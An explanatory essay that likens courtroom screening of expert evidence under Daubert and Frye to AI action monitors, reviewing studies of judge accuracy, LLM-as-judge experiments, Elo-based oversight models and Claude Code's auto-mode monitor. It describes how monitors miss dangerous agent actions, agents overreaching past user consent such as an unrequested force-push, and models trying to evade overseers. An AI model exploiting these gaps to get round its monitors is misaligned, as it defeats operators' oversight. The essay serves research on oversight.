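### What changed after *Daubert*

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to admit expert testimony only if the judge abused their discretion. A trial judge's mistake about science is therefore often final. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must screen every kind of expert, not only scientists.

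A 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text. Daniel Capra, who worked on the change as the rules committee's reporter, explains why in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Since 2000 the rule had required judges to find that an expert had enough data and applied the method reliably. Many judges instead left those questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the testimony deserved.

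The amendment also directs judges to check whether the expert's conclusion goes further than the method allows. Capra had found that forensic experts, who analyse evidence such as fingerprints and bullets, overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department would have let these experts claim a "source identification" but not a certain match. Capra writes that he never understood the difference, although people explained it to him at four meetings and he had forty years of experience with evidence law.

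### Whether judges notice flaws

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges found general acceptance the most useful criterion, the one that lets them rely on scientists. Jurs and DeVito (2013) report in *The Stricter Standard* that 32% of the judges in this survey thought the Supreme Court intended *Daubert* to raise the bar for experts, while 23% thought the Court intended to lower it.

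Someone who can't explain a concept may still be able to use it, as many people do with grammar. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this more directly by giving judges descriptions of an expert's research, varying whether the study was sound and whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Overall, 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and the soundness of the study made no difference. If judges should exclude only the flawed studies, their miss rate (flawed studies admitted) was about 17% and their false block rate (sound studies excluded) was about 83%. A judge who admitted 17% of experts at random would have the same error rates. Peer review made no difference either, so the judges weren't successfully relying on the journal's judgment.

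Judges with scientific training were better at rating the quality of evidence. They gave higher ratings to sound studies than untrained judges did, and lower ratings to a study with a confound, meaning something other than the supposed cause that could explain the result. For example, if the people who took a drug were also older than those who didn't, their age might explain why more of them fell ill. Spotting this takes some knowledge of how studies work, but not necessarily much knowledge of the drug.

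Kovera and McAuliff didn't assign the training, so the trained judges may have differed from the untrained ones in other ways. The judges also worked from written descriptions. In a real trial, the other side's expert might have pointed out the confound, and understanding a confound is much easier than discovering it.

A survey by CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, is more encouraging. Judges tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lawyers did, and less than some practitioners, even though practitioners know more about their methods. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, although this doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence.

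### Whether the choice of test matters

If judges can't apply the *Daubert* criteria, replacing *Frye* with *Daubert* might change very little. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) looked for an effect on defendants' lawyers, who have good reason to notice which court is more likely to exclude the other side's experts.

A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, which is called removal. The law on injuries stays the same, but the federal rules of evidence apply, and federal courts have followed *Daubert* since 1993. If defendants think *Daubert* is stricter than *Frye*, they would have a reason to leave a state court that follows *Frye*, and they would lose that reason if the state adopted *Daubert*.

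Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in 1997, while neighbouring New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon give figures from which one can calculate the share of all injury and similar cases that defendants removed to federal court in the three years before and after the switch.

| Area | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| Eastern New York | 0.57% | 0.70% |

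Connecticut's rate fell relative to New York's, as one would expect if defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter. But with only one rate per year for each area, Cheng and Yoon couldn't tell this difference from chance.

They then compared sixteen states from 1994 to 2000, using the model

*R* = α + (effect of the year) + (effect of the state) + δ*D* + ε.

Here *R* is the removal rate in percentage points, α is a constant, *D* is 1 if the state followed *Daubert* that year and 0 if it didn't, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The estimate of δ, the effect of *Daubert*, was −0.005, which is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.17. The average removal rate in *Frye* states was only 0.78%, so the data are consistent with *Daubert* raising or lowering the rate by a fifth.

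Cheng and Yoon suggest that *Daubert* made judges more alert to bad science, whichever test their state officially used. If so, reformers should spend less effort on the wording of the test and more on teaching judges about science.

Jurs and DeVito drew about four million cases from the same data sources as Cheng and Yoon and reached the opposite conclusion. In thirteen *Frye* states, the share of injury cases in federal court that had arrived by removal rose from 25.9% to 32.7% after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*. When five states later adopted *Daubert*, the probability of removal was 25.1%, compared with 30.3% without state adoption. They also argue that Cheng and Yoon miscalculated some removal rates and wrongly included states that had adopted a similar test before the federal courts did.

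Their evidence has weaknesses too. All federal courts switched at once, so anything else that changed around 1993 could have contributed to the first increase. The second effect disappeared when they measured removals as a share of cases filed in state courts. And their results probably look more certain than they are, because they treated four million cases as independent observations even though the rule changed only once in each state.

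Other studies also conflict. According to *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill found that reliability was an issue in 68% to 71% of the federal decisions they examined from the four years before *Daubert*, and in 76% to 89% of those from the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. But Jennifer Groscup and her colleagues examined 693 appeal decisions in criminal cases and found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts. *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?* (Helland and Klick, 2009) found very little evidence that a state's adoption of *Daubert* changed what sort of experts people hired.

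Federal judges in civil cases probably became stricter after 1993, but it's less clear that the wording of the test was responsible. It's also unclear whether they became more accurate, because a stricter judge will exclude more good experts as well as more bad ones, and court records don't show which experts were right. Kovera and McAuliff could measure accuracy only because they had put the flaws in the studies themselves.

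### Borrowed judgment for action monitors

An action monitor can also rely on whether others accept something it can't evaluate itself. Suppose an agent wants to install a software package. The monitor may be unable to tell whether the code is safe, but it can check whether thousands of other projects use the package and whether security researchers have reported problems. This check will block some good new packages, just as *Frye* excludes some good new science. It will also miss a popular package that somebody tampered with yesterday.

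General acceptance is less useful when admissibility depends on context. Under *Daubert*, a judge who accepts a method must still ask whether the expert applied it properly in this case, and the method's acceptance by other experts doesn't show that. Similarly, programmers generally accept `git reset --hard` as a normal command, but that doesn't show whether this user has uncommitted work to lose.

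The number of experts who agree is also weak evidence if their judgments aren't independent. Agreement among scientists is informative partly because they work in different laboratories and like to prove one another wrong. Ten language models trained on similar data may agree because they all make the same mistake.

Kozinski's question about where research came from might be more useful. If an agent rewrites part of a program and then writes the tests that the new code passes, those tests resemble research prepared for a lawsuit. A test a programmer wrote last year is better evidence, because nobody wrote it to get this change approved. A simple monitor can check who wrote a test and when, but determining whether the test covers what matters would take more ability.

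Courts have several advantages that monitors usually lack. One is that a jury can still reject expert testimony after a judge admits it, whereas an action goes ahead once a monitor allows it. This is partly why a "more likely than not" standard can suit a court but would be reckless for a monitor deciding whether an agent may wipe a database.

Judges also have help finding the doubtful cases. They need to rule on an expert's reliability only if one side objects, and that side usually has money at stake and an expert of its own. A monitor has to check every action, and nobody tells it which ones deserve attention unless the operator adds a critic, as in debate between AI systems. Judges can take weeks to read both sides' arguments, but a monitor has to decide on each command quickly. A losing party can also appeal, though *Joiner* makes success unlikely, whereas some actions a monitor approves,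 such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

An expert witness also rarely knows far more than every other expert. If a toxicologist exaggerates, the other side can hire another who knows just as much, and *Frye* works only because there are other scientists to ask. An agent might be more capable than every person and every other model available to its operator. The operator could ask another copy of the agent for a second opinion, but that copy might have the same blind spots or the same reasons to mislead. The courts' experience is therefore better evidence about monitoring agents that still have peers.

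## How accuracy depends on the capability of judge and judged

Researchers can test how a language model's accuracy as a judge depends on its own capability and on that of the model it judges. They can vary the two models separately, keep the questions the same, and compare every verdict with a known answer.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested GPT-4o and fourteen open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model solved problems and judged solutions from all fifteen. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. The judge saw the problem and a solution, but not the right answer. It wrote out its reasoning and then declared the solution correct or incorrect.

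If the judge were an action monitor, accepting a wrong solution would be a miss and rejecting a correct one would be a false block. In these experiments, misses depended mainly on which system wrote the solution, and false blocks mainly on how hard the problem was.

### Strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to see

When judging mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the strong solver's mistakes didn't simply come from harder problems.

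Weak solvers often made mistakes that were easy to spot. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of them in better solvers' work. A strong solver might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the later steps are all consistent with one another. Similarly, if an agent wrongly concludes that a company's database is a test copy, every command it then proposes may be sensible for a test copy, and a monitor that looks for inconsistencies won't find any.

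Errors in the answer key may have caused some of the strong solvers' correct solutions to be marked wrong, which would exaggerate the effect somewhat.

A stronger solver also makes fewer mistakes, which partly makes up for the judge's difficulty in spotting them. In the following example, the judge has Qwen2.5-72B's two miss rates and accepts 90% of correct solutions. The 90% and the solvers' success rates are invented.

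| Per 100 solutions | Weak solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong solutions | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 19 | 17 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are right | 65% | 81% |

The strong solver makes a third as many mistakes as the weak one, but nearly as many get past the judge. Judging raises the share of correct solutions from 40% to 65% for the weak solver, but only from 80% to 81% for the strong one. An operator who upgrades the agent and keeps the old monitor may still get better work overall, but almost all of the improvement will come from the agent.

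Zhou and colleagues measured something similar on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 percentage points ahead of Gemma-2-9B, but only 2.5 points ahead after GPT-4o had filtered out the solutions it judged wrong. So an operator with a good monitor might do nearly as well with a weaker agent, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

### When the judge's own ability matters

Judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which leads to errors when the judge's own answer is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections came with a mistake in its own working. A monitor that works out what it would have done and blocks anything else would make the same kind of error whenever the agent finds a good method that the monitor doesn't know.

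A judge that is better at solving problems should therefore be better at judging them. This was true on average across all problems, and the relationship was nearly linear, but it varied with difficulty. In the table, difficulty is the average share of attempts that the fifteen models got right. Accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions a judge accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

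| Problems | Share of attempts right | Accuracy as the judge's own ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, rises a little and then stays at about 65%; flat in the other two subjects |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once the judge can solve about 90% of the problems itself |

On the easiest problems, a judge's solving ability no longer helps predict its accuracy, because nearly every judge can solve them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all of these problems, but their accuracy as judges still differed by about 10 points. Finding someone else's mistake apparently takes somewhat different skills from solving the problem.

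The results on hard problems are the most relevant to people who worry about very capable agents. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both were about 70% accurate as judges. Zhou and colleagues infer that judges become more accurate only once their ability passes some threshold, which none of their models had reached. This is plausible, but without a model above the supposed threshold, the experiment can't show that one exists. Accuracy might have stayed flat even for much more capable judges.

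On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, judges did worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options, the right answer is A, and the judge always wrongly prefers B or C. It will reject every solution that says A and accept about half of the wrong solutions, because they match its own answer. Averaged over right and wrong solutions, its accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

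When the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, filtering solutions with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, improved the results about as much as filtering them with a larger one, GPT-4o. But neither judge improved the results by more than about 10 points under those conditions. The small judge matched the large one because the large one didn't help much either, so the result is only weak evidence in favor of cheap monitors.

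### Later and larger tests

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with two models that reason at length before answering. Stronger solvers' mistakes were still harder to detect. Unlike the original judges, the reasoning models got better at spotting wrong solutions as the problems became easier.

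In an independent study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers on nine benchmarks and used 21 of them as judges. Better solvers again tended to be more accurate judges. But they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from a different family. This exception matters for anyone choosing a monitor.

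Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of judging as

gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (share of all solutions that are right),

which is 25 points for the weak solver in the earlier example and about 1 point for the strong one. Judges gained most on solutions from other families and least on their own. The more alike the solver and the judge were in the solutions they produced, the smaller the gain. One reason may be that recent models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and only 1–2% of Llama 3's, so a second check by the same model may have little left to find. A monitor from another company might therefore be a better choice than a copy of the agent, even if it is somewhat less capable.

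*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined, with newer models, whether a model judges badly where it can't do the work itself. The researchers started with good answers to difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash put an error into each. In one example, a command to delete inactive users from a database loses its condition and deletes every user. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, so that one of the two was clearly better.

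Gemini 3 Flash then had to pick the better revision. It was right in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% where it could fix the error only with feedback. The errors it couldn't fix unaided were probably harder for everyone, so its own inability may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. Still, 72.2% is well above guessing, so a model can often recognise a repair it couldn't have made without feedback.

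In the same study, a more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. This resembles the result about strong solvers. Again, part of the drop may be due to the errors themselves, because those that defeated Gemini 3 Flash were probably harder.

### A rating for overseers

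Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another from the difference between their scores. Engels uses the same system for oversight. Each model gets one rating for how well it oversees and another for how well it does as the system an overseer is trying to catch. The overseer's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₐ − *E*ₒ)/400)),

where *E*ₒ is the overseer's rating and *E*ₐ is the rating of the system it oversees. If the ratings are equal, *p* is 50%. If the overseer is 200 points behind, it succeeds 24% of the time. If it is 400 points behind, then

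*p* = 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11,

or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it is down to 1%.

These are ratings for skill at a particular task, so being 400 points behind in general ability may mean being much further behind at the task, or not behind at all. To connect the two, Engels uses a curve with a floor, a slope and a ceiling. For a system with general ability *g*, the task rating is

- the floor, if *g* ≤ *g*₁
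- the floor + α(*g* − *g*₁), if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- the ceiling, if *g* ≥ *g*₂

Skill stays at its floor until general ability reaches *g*₁, then rises by α points for each additional point of general ability until it reaches its ceiling at *g*₂.

Skill at some games has a ceiling. In one counting game, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then reaching 6, 11, 16 and 21, because they can answer any move with one that brings the sum of the two to 5. Someone who knows this trick plays as well as a superintelligence would. When Engels had language models write programs to play the game, the models' ratings rose with their general ability and then levelled off once they had found the trick.

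Suppose an overseer has a task rating of 1,200. The agent's task rating stays at 1,000 until its general ability reaches 1,000, then rises one point for each further point of general ability, up to a maximum of 1,400.

| Agent's general ability | Agent's task rating | Overseer's chance of success | Chance if there were no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 50% | 50% |
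| 1,400 | 1,400 | 24% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 1,400 | 24% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 24% | 1% |

The agent's rating stops rising at 1,400, however intelligent the agent becomes. If the operator can find an overseer rated 1,800, that overseer will succeed 91% of the time against even the most intelligent agent. Without this ceiling, the operator would need a better overseer each time the agent improved.

Operators can sometimes restrict an agent's actions so that, past some point, more intelligence doesn't help it evade the monitor. If the agent can't change a repository's visibility setting, for example, no amount of intelligence will help it get a public repository past a monitor that reads the setting from the server.

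### Why the slopes differed

Engels fitted these curves to four games in which a model tries to get past an overseer: a party game where players look for a hidden enemy, a debate with a judge, a search for faults hidden in code, and a role-played story about an AI company. The fourteen models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to ChatGPT-4o. Engels measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

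| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the overseen model |
|---|---|---|
| Party game | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Rises | Almost none |
| Role-played story | Rises | Almost none |
| Faults in code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |

In the debates, more capable models argued more skilfully for both the wrong answer and the right one, so the two effects probably cancelled out. Nothing similar offset the gains from a more capable judge, so it judged better. In the role-played story, models of all abilities tried much the same things, which may be why the stronger ones didn't do better.

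In the code game, which is the closest to what many action monitors do, the overseen models improved faster than the overseers. This is less worrying than it looks, because it reflects how often weak models failed to produce a fault that worked. When a fault did work, it was no more likely to escape notice if a more capable model had written it. Even the most capable models won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers.

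The scoring may also partly explain why the overseers' performance rose only slowly with capability. It counted whether an overseer flagged a faulty program but not whether it would have flagged a sound one, so a weak overseer that flags every program does well. In *AgentTrust*'s tests, greater ability mostly reduced false alarms, a benefit this game's scoring couldn't capture.

Engels uses the fitted curves to predict how often the overseer would succeed if it were 400 points behind in general ability. The predicted success rates are 13.5% for the party game, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the story. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations from smaller gaps, because the models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The predictions assume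 that the slopes continue as straight lines with no ceiling.

The predictions also allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to hold. In the simplest case, skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and an overseer has an advantage of *A* points over an equally able opponent. The chance of covering a gap of *D* points in *n* equal steps is then

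[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*).

When the judge is 400 points weaker than the system it judges and has no advantage as overseer, one step of oversight succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two steps succeeds 6% of the time. With an advantage of 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, and even then adding too many steps lowers the success rate because each one can fail.

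### A threshold or a gap

The Elo formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so if the monitor and the agent both gain 300 points at the task, the monitor's chance of success stays the same. Some researchers think the monitor's absolute competence matters more than this difference, at least for today's models. In their view, a monitor needs a minimum level of competence, which includes the ability to consider that what it has been told might be false. They think a monitor below that level will fail even against a mediocre agent, while one above it can oversee agents well beyond its own ability.

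*No One Monitor Fits All* compares five models as monitors of AI agents, using five strategies, including questioning and debate, on two types of task. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent case, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 did well by looking for misbehaviour directly. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with a form of debate in which it read only the debaters' arguments. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved less whichever strategy it used.

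This result is consistent with a capability threshold, because the monitors that most needed help were the least able to use it. The benefit could also increase gradually with capability, since five models are too few to distinguish the two patterns. The capability needed to benefit from a strategy may differ from the capability needed to monitor well. GPT-5 was already a good monitor and had little need for a strategy.

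Giving monitors more information didn't always help either. On tasks where agents could cheat to score well, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled the monitors, and the version of debate that hid the agent's work did best on average across the five models.

A second test comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in which weak judges sometimes benefited from a critic. The paper also describes its results as a threshold effect. The table below adds how often each model could solve the problems on its own.

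| Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Did a critic help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | No |
| Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | Yes |

The gap between the strong model and the judge doesn't predict the outcome. The first two pairs both have a gap of 9 points but opposite results, and critics helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps. A threshold in the ability to solve the problems doesn't predict it either, because Gemini 3 Flash could hardly solve any of the puzzles.

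Apart from how good the critic was, accuracy seems to have depended on whether the judge could check a claim once somebody had made it. In one case, a program was supposed to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The judge had accepted a solution that tried to build one with three nodes and a total of 3. A critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for three nodes. The judge worked through the example, agreed and changed its verdict, none of which required it to be able to write the program.

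In another case, a critic correctly told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0, which the code did not contain, and confidently rejected the objection. Being close in capability to the model it judges does not help a judge that makes up evidence.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's miss rate rose with the solver's ability, as did the miss rate of nearly every other judge. This is evidence against the view that a judge only needs to reach some threshold of competence, since the miss rate of a judge above the threshold shouldn't rise with the solver's ability. All of those judges may have been below the threshold, but the view can't be tested until someone specifies the threshold before seeing the results.

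The two views are also compatible if tasks have ceilings. When the agent's skill stops rising at some level, as in the example with a ceiling of 1,400, a monitor far enough above that level can handle any agent, so there is a threshold. Checking whether a payee is on a register is a task of this kind. On other tasks the agent's skill keeps rising, and the competence a monitor needs rises with it. Finding a subtle fault in an expert's code is probably one of these.

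Comparisons of newer monitors don't show which of the two views is right. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), monitors that scored lower than the agent on an index of general capability reduced misbehaviour by 13.3 percentage points, and those that scored higher reduced it by 27.2 points. The margins of error overlap, and the higher-scoring monitors were more capable both in absolute terms and relative to the agent, so either view could explain the difference. Experiments in which a weaker trusted model watches a stronger agent, such as those in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), show that weaker monitors can work, but that the results depend on how the monitoring is arranged and what the agent knows about it.

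Wherever the threshold lies, training can help a small model reach it. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* reports that Qwen3.5-27B, when trained to detect agents that secretly work against their users, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models without that training. The strongest general models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still better, though they cost more to run. In Engels's terms, training raises a model's task rating without changing its general ability. A larger model isn't always a better choice of judge, either. Apollo Research (2026) lists Opus 4.6, along with several small models, as rarely worth choosing as the only judge of coding agents because other models dominate them.

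### Questions without an answer key

Most of these experiments used mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, so the researchers could tell which verdicts were right. Many questions about admissibility have no answer key, and the results may not carry over directly to them.

An action's difficulty for the agent may have little to do with its difficulty for the monitor. An agent might spend hours writing brilliant code and then ask to push it to a private repository, which the monitor can approve after reading one setting. Or it might propose to delete a single folder, which takes no skill but may be hard for the monitor to judge if it is unclear whether the user still wants the contents. The finding that strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot applies more directly to rules about the quality or effects of the agent's work, such as a rule against changes that lock users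 out, than to rules about who gave permission.

The judges' method of solving the problem and comparing answers also works differently for an action monitor. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a judge that solves it correctly can reject every solution that disagrees. But a user's request usually allows several acceptable actions, so a monitor that knew exactly what it would have done in the agent's place would still have to decide whether a different action was also acceptable.

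It is also harder to measure how good a judge is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their experiment with real conversations in which users had complained about an answer in their own words. An automated check determined whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and the researchers compared a sample of its decisions with human ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors and 0.24 for the real complaints.

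On the real complaints, when Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the one that had supposedly fixed the problem only 34% of the time. This may understate the judge's accuracy because, with a kappa of 0.24, some of those revisions may not have fixed the problem, and the judge may have been right to prefer the other one. An operator who tests a monitor on requests from real users will have the same difficulty, and may need several people to label each case before the monitor's error rates are reliable.

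## What monitors of coding agents catch and miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how the action monitors for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, handle requests from real users. These requests don't come labeled with the correct decisions. By default, both agents used to stop and ask the programmer before a risky step. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, a language model now makes most of those decisions.

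### How a command reaches Claude Code's monitor

Many actions never reach the model. In the design that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out in March 2026, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, plus any commands the user has chosen to always allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later with version control.
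3. For everything else, the monitor makes a quick check. It answers only yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the quick check says to block, the same model looks at the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.

After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

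Fixed rules take little compute to apply, but people often write them too broadly. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any command that runs Python. A Python program can delete files or upload passwords, so such a rule allows nearly everything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as one that allows a particular test command.

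Prohibitions are hard to write as fixed rules for a different reason. A permission rule can match a command or a file path, but "never commit secrets" depends on what is in the file. Many developers put security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-English instructions that Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automated classifier to estimate that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules overall and 6.9% of those about authorisation or approval. Human checks of a sample suggested that the real share was even lower.

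The monitor therefore works from rules written in prose. In March it came with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off security logs. Users can add block rules, exceptions and trusted locations, such as their company's repositories and storage. By default, the trusted list includes little beyond the project itself. Anthropic advises users to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer, which only makes sense if the monitor can understand such a description.

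Some block rules are absolute. For instance, the monitor must block sending secrets to an outside address even if the user requests it. Other rules don't apply if the user asked for that exact action, so the monitor has to work out what the user asked for.

### What the reasoning bought

Anthropic measured the quick check alone and then the full process.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Full process |
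|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work | Good actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In each of the 52 overreaching actions, the agent went further than its user wanted, and either the employee refused or somebody flagged the action afterwards. A 17% miss rate means that about nine of them were missed. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

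Suppose the monitor judges 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. This assumed rate is low because dangerous actions seem to be rare.

| | Dangerous actions caught | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | About 9 | About 850 | 1% |
| Full process | About 8 | About 40 | 17% |

The reasoning step lets through roughly one more dangerous action and about 810 more good ones. Unlike Haryanto's second check, it can only loosen a verdict, because it only reconsiders actions that the quick check would have blocked. It is fairly selective, since Anthropic's percentages imply that it released about 95% of the good actions that the quick check had stopped and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

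Both steps use the same model and the same information, so the monitor became more accurate about what it blocked by using more computation, not by gaining general ability or knowledge. Anthropic limited the extra computation by using it only where the quick check had found something suspicious.

As with any blocking threshold, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed actions and wrongful blocks do. In this example, the full process is better unless one missed action does more harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. A wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent tends to find another way. Losing a company's production database is probably worse than 780 retries, but losing an hour's experimental code isn't. A user who runs into 850 wrongful blocks may also switch the monitor off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to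 infrastructure themselves.

### "Clean up the PR"

When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the monitor had usually identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push.

A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review. A force-push replaces the history stored on the server and can wipe out colleagues' work. Cleaning up a PR can require a force-push, for example to combine ten untidy commits into one, but fixing a typo in the description doesn't. So the user's request doesn't make clear whether a force-push is allowed.

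Hart would put this case in the penumbra of "clean up". The monitor had the rule and interpreted the command correctly, but misjudged whether the user's sentence counted as permission. Its instructions already classed whatever the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but the monitor could still misapply them, like Kant's doctor. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

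This is good evidence that applying a rule takes judgment, although "most of the misses" may be only a handful of cases. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor needs to be as capable as the agent. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent at launch could be Sonnet 4.6 or the more capable Opus 4.6, so in some sessions there was no capability gap. The agent had also misjudged what its user wanted, or it wouldn't have proposed the action, and a monitor of equal ability might make the same mistake.

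The product's current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, now describes a stricter test of consent. A user must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. Permission also covers only one action unless the user clearly grants it for longer.

This approach follows the pattern Schauer describes. The monitor checks whether the user named this particular thing, which is easier than judging whether the user would agree to it but sometimes gives a worse result. A user who wanted the force-push but said so loosely has to repeat the request in more detail. That is a minor inconvenience when the user is at the keyboard and has the authority to settle the matter. The monitor must still judge which detail makes an action dangerous.

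Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the reason for it has passed. But the monitor finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time. In a long session, Claude Code shortens older messages to save space, which can remove the restriction. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

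### People who stop reading

The obvious alternative to a monitor is the user, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the two. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent and decide whether to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured which commands they approved.

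The testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the monitor's rate stayed the same.

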